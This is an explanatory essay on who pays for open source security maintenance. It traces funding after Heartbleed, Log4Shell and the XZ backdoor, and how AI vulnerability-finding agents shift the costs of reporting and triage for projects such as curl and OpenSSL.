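# Who pays to secure open source infrastructure once AI agents can maintain it

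## Why widely used open source code is short of money

Open source software is software whose source code, the text programmers write, is published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without paying or asking permission. Much of it consists of libraries, collections of ready-made code that developers add to their own programs instead of writing the same functions again. Developers usually work on a library on a platform such as GitHub and distribute it through a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, as Ubuntu's *The foundations of software* explains. Banks, hospitals, governments and AI companies all depend on open source code. Eghbal's 2016 report for the Ford Foundation, *Roads and Bridges*, called it digital infrastructure and referred to the "unseen labor" behind it.

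A library that a program uses is a dependency of that program. Libraries have dependencies too, so a developer who installs one package often receives many others they didn't choose. Programmers call the original project "upstream" and everyone who builds on its code or ships it "downstream".

The best recent figures on the scale of open source use come from Black Duck, a company that sells code audits. Its *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that its staff examined between November 2024 and October 2025, 98% of which contained open source. The average application had 1,180 open source components, up from 911 a year earlier, and 64% of the components in a typical codebase were indirect dependencies, which are included because another package needs them. The sample is not random, since many of the codebases came from companies in the middle of a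 merger or acquisition, but this is unlikely to change the finding that nearly all commercial codebases contain open source.

A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. Anyone can propose a change to most projects. A group of vetted contributors usually decides what enters the official code (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). That group ranges from one person with a day job to hundreds of members.

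### What security maintenance consists of

Security work on a project usually begins when an outsider reports a possible flaw. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, normally receives six or seven such reports a month, but it received more than 30 in one month of heavy AI-assisted reporting, according to *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up* from the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts the project. Volunteers do most of the work.

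A maintainer has to triage each report by reproducing the flaw, comparing it with earlier reports and judging whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in ordinary use. If the flaw is real, somebody has to write a fix. Somebody else should review it, because a hasty fix can break other functions or introduce another vulnerability, but a project with one maintainer may have nobody else to ask. The maintainer then has to test and release the fix, often for several older versions that people still run.

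Telling the public about a flaw is a separate job. In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the maintainers keep a flaw secret among a few parties until a fix is ready, then publish both. If they publish too early, attackers learn of the flaw before users can protect themselves. The published flaw normally receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. CVE counts are a poor measure of how bad software is, because they can rise when the issuer changes, even if the software hasn't become worse. In early 2024 the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, gained the power to issue its own CVE numbers, and kernel entries rose from 290 in 2023 to more than 3,500 in 2024, by Black Duck's account.

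None of this protects a bank until the bank installs the new version. If an application contains many components, each may need its own patch and release, in sequence, before the application is safe. Many companies never complete these updates. Black Duck found four old flaws in jQuery, a library for web pages, each in at least a quarter of the codebases it audited, years after the project released patches. So downstream users bear part of the cost of security, however much anyone pays upstream. But they can install a fix only if someone upstream has made one, and 93% of the audited codebases contained at least one component with no development for two years.

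### How many people do the work, and for what pay

In October 2026 a Reddit user downloaded the full history of 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers rely on, and counted everyone who had written ten or more changes in the past year. In 11 of the projects, only one or two people had. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) describes the count and names some of these people. Paul Eggert, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, coordinates the file that at least four billion phones use to work out local time, and made 218 of its 251 changes in the past year. Todd Miller has maintained sudo, the command that grants administrator rights on Macs and Linux servers, since the early 1990s. In February 2026 he publicly sought a sponsor.

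Eight of the 23 projects showed no money from the four public funding sources that the Reddit user checked, but projects can have other income. One of the eight is SQLite, a database in practically every phone, whose developers have long earned their living from corporate members and support contracts. The 23 projects were also hand-picked, so they may not be representative of open source as a whole.

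*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 718,750 PyPI packages. It estimated the effect on other packages if the upkeep of each one improved or collapsed. The researchers gave every package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its activity over the previous 90 days. They calculated a package's impact by multiplying the change in its score by the number of packages that rely on it, directly or indirectly, including the package itself. About 80% of the total impact came from 730 packages, or 0.1% of the set. Of those 730, 311 (42.6%) had a single maintainer. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers counted any project under a personal account as the work of one person, even though others may help maintain it.

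The newest detailed survey of maintainers' pay dates from mid-2024, when Tidelift, a company that collects subscriptions from corporate users and passes part of the money to maintainers, questioned more than 400 of them. Asked to choose one label, 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, but only 47% said they received nothing when they could tick every source of income that applied. In *Who's paying the maintainers?*, Grams suggests that the people who account for the difference earn so little that they do not think of it as pay. The share who said they received nothing has barely changed since 2021.

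| Source of income, mid-2024 (several answers allowed) | Share of maintainers |
|---|---|
| Donation programmes such as GitHub Sponsors | 25% |
| Employer, with maintenance as part of the job | 24% |
| Tidelift | 19% |
| Companies other than the employer | 5% |
| Individuals | 5% |
| Open source foundations | 3% |
| Governments and other public bodies | 1% |
| No pay | 47% |

About 30% of the respondents to Tidelift's survey were its own partners, so the sample probably contains more paid maintainers than the wider population. A German survey from the same year may instead overrepresent unpaid maintainers, since the Sovereign Tech Fund, a public funder, ran it while designing a paid fellowship. *What open source maintainers shared with us* (Swillus, 2024) reports that 33% of the German survey's 536 respondents were unpaid and wanted pay, around 30% earned something but not enough to live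 on, and 31% worked alone. Neither survey weights the answers by how many people use the code, so neither shows what share of the maintainers of the most critical code goes unpaid.

Low pay does not stop people from becoming maintainers, but it seems to affect whether they stay. According to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% of surveyed maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. In the same survey, 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey.

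### Why the users who benefit do not pay

Open source code is worth a great deal to its users. Zorz cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. But a fix to open source code is a public good, meaning that one person's use does not use it up and non-payers cannot be excluded. Once a maintainer publishes a corrected version, every user can download it, whether or not they helped pay for it.

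Economists state the problem as two conditions that come apart. Suppose that a fix costs *C*, and that each user *i* gains *b*ᵢ from it. The fix is worth making when the gains of all users together exceed the cost:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *C*

But one user will pay for it alone only if that user's own gain exceeds the whole cost:

*b*ᵢ > *C*

Suppose 1,000 firms use a library, each would gain $500 from a certain fix, and the fix costs $20,000. Together the firms would gain $500,000, twenty-five times the cost. But any firm that bought the fix alone would lose $19,500, so no firm buys it.

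If the 1,000 firms split the bill evenly, each pays $20 and ends up $480 ahead. But a firm that stays out while the others pay ends up $500 ahead, and one missing $20 will hardly ever decide whether the fix happens. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a good that others pay for. A smaller group has the same problem. Forty-one firms could cover the cost at about $488 each and still come out $12 ahead, but each would rather be one of the 959 that don't pay.

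A single firm would pay for the fix if it had more to gain or if the fix cost less. If one of the firms were a cloud provider that stood to gain $50,000, it would pay for the fix itself and the other 999 would get it free. This is probably part of why code central to a large company's business tends to have salaried developers. If the fix instead cost less than $500, any one of the firms would gain by paying for it alone, so it matters a lot how far AI agents can cut the cost of maintenance.

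Real firms also know far less than the ones in the example. A company whose application has 1,180 components, most of which it never chose, may not know that it uses the library. Scanning package lists would have missed 16% of the components that Black Duck's auditors identified, because developers had copied the code in by hand or included it in some other form. Even a company with a complete list would struggle to estimate how much it would have lost in an attack that did not happen. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), the report of a workshop of researchers and practitioners, lists among its urgent open questions how to fund long-term maintenance when its effects are so diffuse and hard to measure.

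Free-riding is common but not universal. The Linux Foundation (2025) found that 42% of organisations in Europe actively contribute to the projects they depend on, while 30% use open source and contribute nothing back. Contributions also tend to miss the most important code. Tsakpinis and colleagues found that the 20,433 PyPI packages whose owners had received at least one donation through GitHub Sponsors covered about 28% of the modelled impact of better maintenance, while their own list of 730 packages covered 80%. Only a third of those 730 had a donation link, although nearly all gave a contact address. Funding is also uneven among the large foundations. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer labour and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million. Large sums have tended to arrive after a disaster, as with Heartbleed,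 a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that researchers disclosed in 2014.

### Why the licence brings neither income nor a duty

A software seller can withhold the product until the customer pays. A maintainer gives up that option by adopting an open source licence, because everyone who has a copy may use it and give it to others. Typical licences, such as the MIT licence, also provide the code "as is" and disclaim all warranty. The maintainer therefore doesn't promise that the code works, that it is safe, or that it will be fixed later, though how well such a disclaimer would hold up in court is a separate question. A bank that finds a security flaw in an open source library has no contract with the maintainer and no agreed response time.

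The bank can buy such a promise from a company like Red Hat, which charges for supporting its own distribution of Linux. But the upstream projects inside that distribution are still "community supported", as Black Duck points out, and the fee gives the bank no claim on the people who run them.

Maintainers disagree about what they owe users. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, argued in a well-known post that users of open source have no right to complain about what they receive as a gift. Lefkowitz (2026), in *Who Is Open Source About?*, rejects that view and argues that publishing code begins a long, mostly unspoken relationship that carries obligations. Those obligations are social, though, and Lefkowitz is as impatient as Hickey with companies that expect free support. Nobody in this argument thinks users have an enforceable right to repairs.

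A maintainer can also run legal risks while earning nothing from the project. In 2011 an astrology software company sued Eggert and Arthur David Olson, the founder of the time zone file, claiming that some of the file's historical data came from an atlas the company owned. The project's mailing list and download site went offline until the organisation that manages internet addresses took them over. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the two men for free, and the company dropped the case in February 2012.

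### Who could pay

GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* argues for public money and says that "too few feel responsible for paying the tab". There are four main candidates to pay. Companies that use the code have the most to lose from a flaw in it, and some already pay by employing maintainers or joining a foundation. AI companies also build on open source, and they sell the agents that now find its flaws, so they can give model access as well as cash. Governments can spread the cost over all taxpayers, including those who would not have paid voluntarily. Customers of security vendors pay for repaired or vetted versions of open source packages, because a vendor, unlike a maintainer, can withhold its versions from anyone who does not pay.

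## What the money raised after Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the XZ backdoor achieved

Large companies have tried to pay for open source security together, usually after a serious flaw in code they all used. Heartbleed, in 2014, led twelve of them to set up a common fund. Log4Shell, in 2021, led to a plan priced at almost $150 million, most of which went unfunded. The XZ backdoor of 2024 exposed a danger that more money might not have removed.

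### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its features lets a computer check that a connection is still open by sending a short message for the server to repeat. The request states the message's length, but the faulty code never checked that number. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, went unnoticed for two years. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that it exposed 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites.

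At the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, enough to buy roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time, according to an essay in ACM Queue, for more than half a million lines of code. The project also earned money from support contracts and consulting, but never more than $1 million a year. Steve Marquess, who handled the money at the OpenSSL Software Foundation, explained soon after the disclosure that this income had not kept the code in good order because customers paid for particular features, and almost none paid for reviewing or tidying existing code. Only one developer, Stephen Henson, had no other job. Marquess also had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody had time to work on, so the project was short of qualified people as well as money.

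Individuals responded to Heartbleed with about 200 donations in a week, totaling $9,000. Companies responded with the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), which the Linux Foundation announced 17 days after the disclosure. CII asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years, according to *Linux Foundation Aims to Prevent Next Heartbleed, Recruits Tech Giants* (Kerner, 2014). The twelve founders were Amazon, Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NetApp, Rackspace and VMware. Five more companies joined within weeks, and by the end of May the total was $5.4 million, according to eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014). CII did not disclose how much each project received.

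According to OpenSSL (2023), the initiative paid two developers to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years and commissioned a security audit of the project. Donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. They met in person for the first time, with the initiative's support, and drafted the project's first policies on releases, coding style and security.

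Walden measured changes in the code using regression discontinuity, which fits one trend line to the months before a certain date and another to the months after, then measures the jump between them. The number of changes per month rose by about 122, from a base of 46. In a cleanup that began in February 2015, the team removed about 11% of the code, including support for obsolete systems and insecure protocols. The number of automated tests rose from 42 in the version current at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the version current in 2019. Of the 91 vulnerabilities the project fixed from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed.

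It is harder to say how much of this the money caused. Heartbleed brought OpenSSL funding, publicity, volunteers and the attention of security researchers almost at once, and Walden's method cannot separate their effects. In SecurityWeek's *Evolution of OpenSSL Security After Heartbleed*, Matt Caswell, a member of the project's management committee, said that many serious flaws were patched in 2015 and 2016 because researchers had taken a new interest in the code. But the project also began to require that two experienced developers check every change, and a team with one full-time member probably could not have kept that up.

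### How the initiative ended

The initiative did less well with the Network Time Protocol project, whose software synchronizes computers' clocks. It funded both the project and NTPsec, a rival version other developers made from the same code. Both remained short of money and staff, and the initiative renewed neither grant for 2017, as Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* recounts. By then the initiative's own staff said it had more work than it could fund.

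The initiative also tried to find the next Heartbleed before it happened. Its census gave each project a risk score from 0 to 15, based on factors such as the number of recent contributors, the programming language and past CVEs. The highest scores in 2016 went to expat, procmail and unzip, three small and very old programs. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data transfer tool curl, criticised the scoring in *No more heartbleeds please* (2016). Stenberg pointed out that many CVEs can mean that people are looking carefully, and that the list left out some libraries curl relied on. One of those was c-ares, which had no test suite until the initiative paid for one. Someone the initiative funded also sent curl useful bug reports.

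In August 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative and two other industry groups into the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Open Source Security Foundation Announces Education Courses and Participation Initiatives* (OpenSSF, 2020) describes the move of the census, a survey of contributors and a badge for well-run projects to the new foundation. Paying maintainers was apparently a lower priority, since six months after the launch *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (Linux Foundation, 2021) still listed funding for specific critical projects under potential future work. By then OpenSSF had produced courses, scoring tools and research, which help many projects a little but don't give any of them more staff.

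### Log4Shell and the Mobilization Plan

OpenSSF raised its first large sum before Log4Shell. In October 2021, it announced $10 million in commitments from members including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021) presented the money as a response to President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity from earlier that year.

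Two months later, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. Log4j treated certain text in log messages as instructions, so an attacker could put such text into anything a program would log, like a username or a chat message, and Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Volunteers maintained the library, which belonged to the Apache Software Foundation. One of them, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors on GitHub when the news broke. The early damage was smaller than many people feared. In mid-January 2022, MeriTalk reported that attackers had compromised no US federal agency through the flaw, and that most attempts aimed to mine cryptocurrency or take over devices for botnets.

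The White House called companies, agencies and foundations together on 13 January. They discussed how to prevent flaws, how to find and fix them, and how to get fixes to users faster. They also discussed "sustainable mechanisms" to maintain the most important projects, according to the White House (2022). Four months later OpenSSF answered with *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022), which small teams of experts had put together in a few weeks. It set out ten streams of work. These are the prices of seven of them:

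| Stream | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Security training for developers | $4.5M | $3.45M |
| Public risk ratings for 10,000 components | $3.5M | $3.9M |
| Digital signatures on releases | $13M | $4M, plus $10M once |
| Rewriting critical code in safer languages | $5.5M | $2M |
| Emergency team of 30 to 40 experts | $2.75M | $3.05M |
| Scanning tools and expert help for maintainers | $15M | $11M |
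| Outside code reviews, with repairs | $11M | $42M |

The other three streams covered data sharing, inventories of the components in each product, and the security of build systems and package registries. VentureBeat's *Open source security successes, learnings and new money reported by OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega* gives the full price as $147.9 million over two years. More than a third of that was for code reviews of 50 projects in the first year and 200 a year after that. None of the ten streams was a general fund for maintainers' pay, though several would have paid experts to help maintainers.

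Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged just over $30 million, about a fifth of the plan's cost. In *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* (2022), OpenSSF called this a first instalment and said that its supporters, in an informal poll, reported already spending more than $110 million on open source security and employing nearly a hundred people full-time on it. If that is roughly right, the companies were spending far more through their own staff than they were willing to put into a common fund.

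The rest of the money did not arrive. Brian Behlendorf, who ran OpenSSF, told TechTarget (2023) that the $150 million figure "was intended to describe true north". The same year, OpenSSF wrote that carrying out the plan had "faced headwinds". It is unclear how much of the $30 million the six companies paid.

Some of the plan's streams went ahead on a smaller scale, mostly the ones whose results many projects could share. By August 2023, 20,019 developers had enrolled in OpenSSF's security courses. OpenSSF (2024) reported that by late 2024, 62,618 projects on GitHub were signing their releases or other files with Sigstore, a free signing service. The plan had aimed for 50 of the 200 most important projects and 1,000 of the top 10,000, but the total doesn't show how many of those projects took part. OpenSSF reports that its technical council awarded a little over $660,000 to 14 technical initiatives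 in 2025, a quarter of what the plan's emergency team alone would have cost in its first year.

### Alpha-Omega

The largest new source of money for individual projects was Alpha-Omega, a fund that Google and Microsoft started at OpenSSF in February 2022, three months before the plan. Amazon joined later that year. The "Alpha" half works directly with the maintainers of a few critical projects. The "Omega" half was meant to look for flaws in at least 10,000 others, mainly with automated tools.

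In 2023 Alpha-Omega gave ten grants to eight organisations, worth more than $2.8 million, or about $350,000 per organisation (Alpha-Omega, 2024). It credited its quick decisions to having only three funders. In 2025 it put $5.8 million into 14 projects and completed more than 60 audits and other security engagements. The Mobilization Plan had called for 200 full reviews a year by then.

Node.js was among the first projects to benefit, and used the money for a full-time security engineer. *Alpha Omega Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024) describes the project as having moved from reacting to security problems as they came in to having policies in place beforehand. The engineer also triaged reports, prepared security releases and automated part of the work. This description comes from the fund, which has an interest in showing results, but these are everyday jobs that volunteers struggle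 to find time for.

### The XZ backdoor

The XZ backdoor was deliberate, whereas Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes. XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools found on almost every Linux system, and Lasse Collin had maintained it alone for years. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send in useful changes. The following spring, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere, probably part of the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied in June 2022, mentioning long-term mental health problems and reminding them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Jia Tan was already helping him, and by early 2023 could publish releases.

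In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ containing a backdoor. The code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the release archive, not in the public source code. On some Linux systems the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the service that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions and a few frequently updated editions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

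If Collin had earned a living from XZ, the complaints about slow responses would have had less force, and he might have had time to examine a newcomer's work closely. But a sensible funder would have told a project with one overworked maintainer to find a second, and Jia Tan was the obvious candidate, so a grant could easily have ended up paying the attacker. Money for a bigger team would have helped only if someone on it had compared the release archive with the source code or asked what the odd test files were for.

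The security measures that earlier funders had favoured would not have done much better. An audit in 2023 would have come too early to find the backdoor. A digital signature only proves who published a release, and Jia Tan, an authorised publisher, signed the malicious ones. Google's free automated testing covered XZ, but in 2023 Jia Tan persuaded Google to switch off a feature that might have interfered with the backdoor. Paid work did play a part in the discovery, since Freund's employer was paying for work on open source. But Freund found the backdoor by luck while testing a database, which nobody could have planned for.

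The Core Infrastructure Initiative was created as a common fund after Heartbleed, but no equivalent followed the XZ backdoor. GitHub started a fund in November 2024 with $1.25 million from several companies, enough to give 125 projects $10,000 each along with security training. A $10,000 grant can pay for a few weeks of work, but not for a second maintainer.

### Whether the money lasted

People often complain that this kind of funding follows publicity and then ends, and that was largely true after Heartbleed. Caswell said around 2020 that nearly all of OpenSSL's initial funding had ended and the project was back to two full-time developers, not counting those assigned to it by other companies.

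Walden found, though, that most of the improvements in OpenSSL's code were still in place at the end of 2019, and that its complexity was still falling. Support contracts have been the project's main source of income since 2020. In 2023 it had just over 70 of them, enough to pay eight people full-time. By the end of 2025 its commercial arm, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026), had 21 staff, earned all its revenue from support contracts and kept 86% of its customers at renewal. Sponsors have also helped its non-profit arm, the OpenSSL Foundation (2024), to hire. The two organisations wrote half of the 4,555 changes OpenSSL counted in 2025. In 2013, the last full year before Heartbleed, 30 contributors made 469 changes to the main version.

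The emergency money seems to have given OpenSSL time to develop services it could sell. OpenSSL wrote that it had always regarded the initiative's support as short-term. Many of its customers need a certificate that their encryption meets FIPS, a US government standard, and OpenSSL can provide one under the customer's own name. Others pay for fixes to old versions that they have not managed to replace. Few projects have as much to sell, and unzip, for example, has no obvious equivalent.

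Alpha-Omega is a better counterexample, because its spending doubled between 2023 and 2025, and a group including several AI companies added $12.5 million in 2026. But it still depends on a few very large companies, any of which could stop funding it. OpenSSF's first $10 million also doesn't entirely fit the complaint, since it came before Log4Shell, although the executive order behind it was partly a response to earlier attacks.

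### Which projects it reached

The Core Infrastructure Initiative gave its first grants to OpenSSL, the Network Time Protocol project and OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH (Linux Foundation, 2014). These projects were well known, but they were also critical, which made them the obvious place to start. The initiative later paid for less visible work, such as Reproducible Builds, an effort to let anyone check that a finished program matches its source code, and the tests for c-ares.

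The XZ backdoor shows the weakness of deciding which projects to protect by starting with the most important ones. The attacker's target was OpenSSH, which companies had chosen to protect ten years earlier. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but several Linux distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which loaded XZ. Any list of critical projects would have included OpenSSH, but only someone who traced its dependencies as distributions shipped them would have found XZ's maintainer, Lasse Collin.

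Log4Shell prompted the Mobilization Plan, but the plan set aside no money for Log4j's own maintainers. Some of them later got paid work from the German public funder now called the Sovereign Tech Agency.

### Audits or staff

Audits suit funders because they have a fixed price, an end date and a final report. OpenSSL's record suggests they are useful but limited. The Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for an audit of the library in 2016, and Walden found only one published OpenSSL vulnerability credited to the auditors. Continuous testing found more flaws. Sixteen of the project's vulnerability entries list the technique that found the flaw, and in all sixteen it was fuzzing, which means feeding a library huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. Google's free fuzzing service found nine of the sixteen. The comparison is rough because most entries don't list a technique. A second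 audit, whose report was published in 2019, found two flaws in time for the team to fix them before release, so a well-timed audit can prevent harm.

An audit also creates work for whoever has to deal with the findings. The Mobilization Plan allowed for this by including repairs in the price of its reviews, about $210,000 per project per year. That would probably cover an experienced developer's salary at many projects, and the developer would still be there when the next report came in. In the plan, Eric Brewer of Google said the industry was fairly good at finding defects but usually struggled to get them fixed.

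## Which maintenance costs AI agents remove and which they create

Protecting a bank from a security flaw in an open source library it uses takes seven steps: finding the flaw, reporting it, triaging the report, and writing, reviewing, releasing and installing the fix. In 2022, when Brewer described fixing as the harder part, people did most of this work. AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out long tasks with some freedom to act, now do much of the finding and some of the rest. A maintenance agent does such work for a project, such as sorting reports, writing fixes or preparing releases.

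### Finding

Agents have probably cut the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of any other step. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open source code, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Those models include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shares with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software.

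A person still decides what to scan, and whoever runs the scan pays for the computing, but scanning no longer requires much expertise. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) complain in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that anyone with a chatbot can now claim to be a security researcher. Companies can also scan the libraries they use. Quincy Castro, head of security at Chainguard, said that banks had used frontier models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Chainguard has an interest in making this claim because it sells secured versions of open source software, but the claim fits what maintainers report.

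### Reporting

Sending a bug report takes almost no effort. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and says some now receive hundreds at once. Many senders cannot answer a maintainer's follow-up questions, which suggests that an agent did the work and perhaps also sent the report.

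GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories, its notices about known flaws, in May 2026, according to OpenUK, an industry body. That was about four and a half times the monthly average for 2025, when GitHub counted 4,101 over the whole year. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using GitHub's private reporting channel "at record scale" at the end of November.

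The curl project used to pay a bounty for reports of real flaws, but Daniel Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. Many were written by AI, and disproving one could take a long time. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026. After a month's pause, curl began accepting reports again without paying for them, but the number kept growing. It rose from three or four a week in September 2025, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, to about ten a day in one bad week of October 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Money apparently did not attract most of the later reporters.

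The reports had also improved. Robinson dates the change to the spring of 2026, and told Poireault that people like Stenberg had turned "180 degrees" and begun to see the value of AI tools for finding flaws. In Stenberg's project, curl, the number of confirmed flaws awaiting a release rose from five to thirteen in eight days of October, just after a release that had fixed 24.

Better reports can still overwhelm a project. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. In August the OpenSSL team told *Infosecurity* magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

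### Triage

Maintainers do most of the work of triage. At curl, a team of seven experienced maintainers handles reports. Assessing each one usually involves more than one of them and can take from hours to several days. For open source projects in general, Robinson estimates two to eight hours per report, which nobody has budgeted for.

Agents can do part of the work of triaging reported flaws, such as checking whether a flaw can be reproduced and whether someone has reported it before. Aniszczyk and colleagues think this is where AI shows the most promise for relieving maintainers, but they point out that somebody has to pay for the agent. Only some maintainers have an employer or sponsor who does, and even an experienced user can spend a whole budget on one task without getting a useful result.

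OpenSSL's inbox shows how much help an agent would have to give. The monthly load is the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose that each item takes two hours:

- before the surge: 9 × 2 = 18 hours a month
- after the surge: 70 × 2 = 140 hours a month
- after the surge, with an agent that cuts each item to half an hour: 70 × 0.5 = 35 hours a month

The agent saves 105 hours a month, but the maintainers still have about twice their old load. To get back to 18 hours a month, they would have to spend no more than about 15 minutes on each item. These timings don't come from OpenSSL, and some of the 70 items are enquiries that need only a short answer. However, two hours an item is the low end of Robinson's range. At eight hours an item, the load would rise from 72 hours a month to 560, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

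Whoever finds a flaw can take over some of this work by checking it before reporting it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings, judge how serious they are and write the reports. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate overstates how useful the findings are, because it counts flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. It also covers only 17% of all candidates. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed findings.

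Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings, 63% of all it has reported, to maintainers without the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for this. Since October, maintainers have been able to enrol in a free service, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes as meant for projects that already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws. The service may well be worthwhile for such projects, but it moves the work of triage back to their maintainers.

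curl's experience suggests that this cost can be large. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, recounts. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, while nine were still awaiting assessment. curl's code has had more scrutiny than most, so other projects may do better. Anthropic's models also tend to overrate what they find. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the competing figures, mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, against 51.3% for the maintainers.

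curl responded by giving up secrecy for minor flaws. Since 26 October it has asked people to report anything of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess it. In Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the reason is plain: all the key maintainers feel "strained, overloaded". More than 90% of recent years' submissions were below high severity, so the change affects most of the work. It also moves some risk to users, since attackers can read about a minor flaw before a fix exists. curl labels each suspected flaw, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, asks outsiders to add their own judgement. If enough competent people do so, curl will have free help with triage. If few do, the maintainers will still have the same number of reports to read.

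### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried a more expensive way to spare maintainers work. In a pilot, they used a Microsoft system code-named MDASH, which searches for flaws with AI models, and turned its thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes a Microsoft and GitHub trial of suggested fixes for security flaws. A Microsoft security model did the first scan, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, all of which had received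 money from GitHub's security fund. By 15 November, their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had been released.

Manual checking averaged about two days per project. If that means two days of one researcher's time, the pilot needed about 96 hours of checking, or roughly one hour per report sent. If all seven researchers worked both days, checking took nearly seven hours per report. Microsoft paid for this work, which otherwise would have fallen to the maintainers or not happened.

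The maintainers still had work to do. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour, though the checked reports with suggested fixes were much quicker to handle. The half hour per item in the OpenSSL example is therefore optimistic for an ordinary report. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now maintainers' limited time to fix flaws, rather than finding them.

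### Writing the fix

An agent can draft a fix in minutes, which saves the maintainer some work if whoever reports the vulnerability includes it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and to offer help making it production-ready. If the report has no usable patch, the maintainer has to write one or pay for an agent to try.

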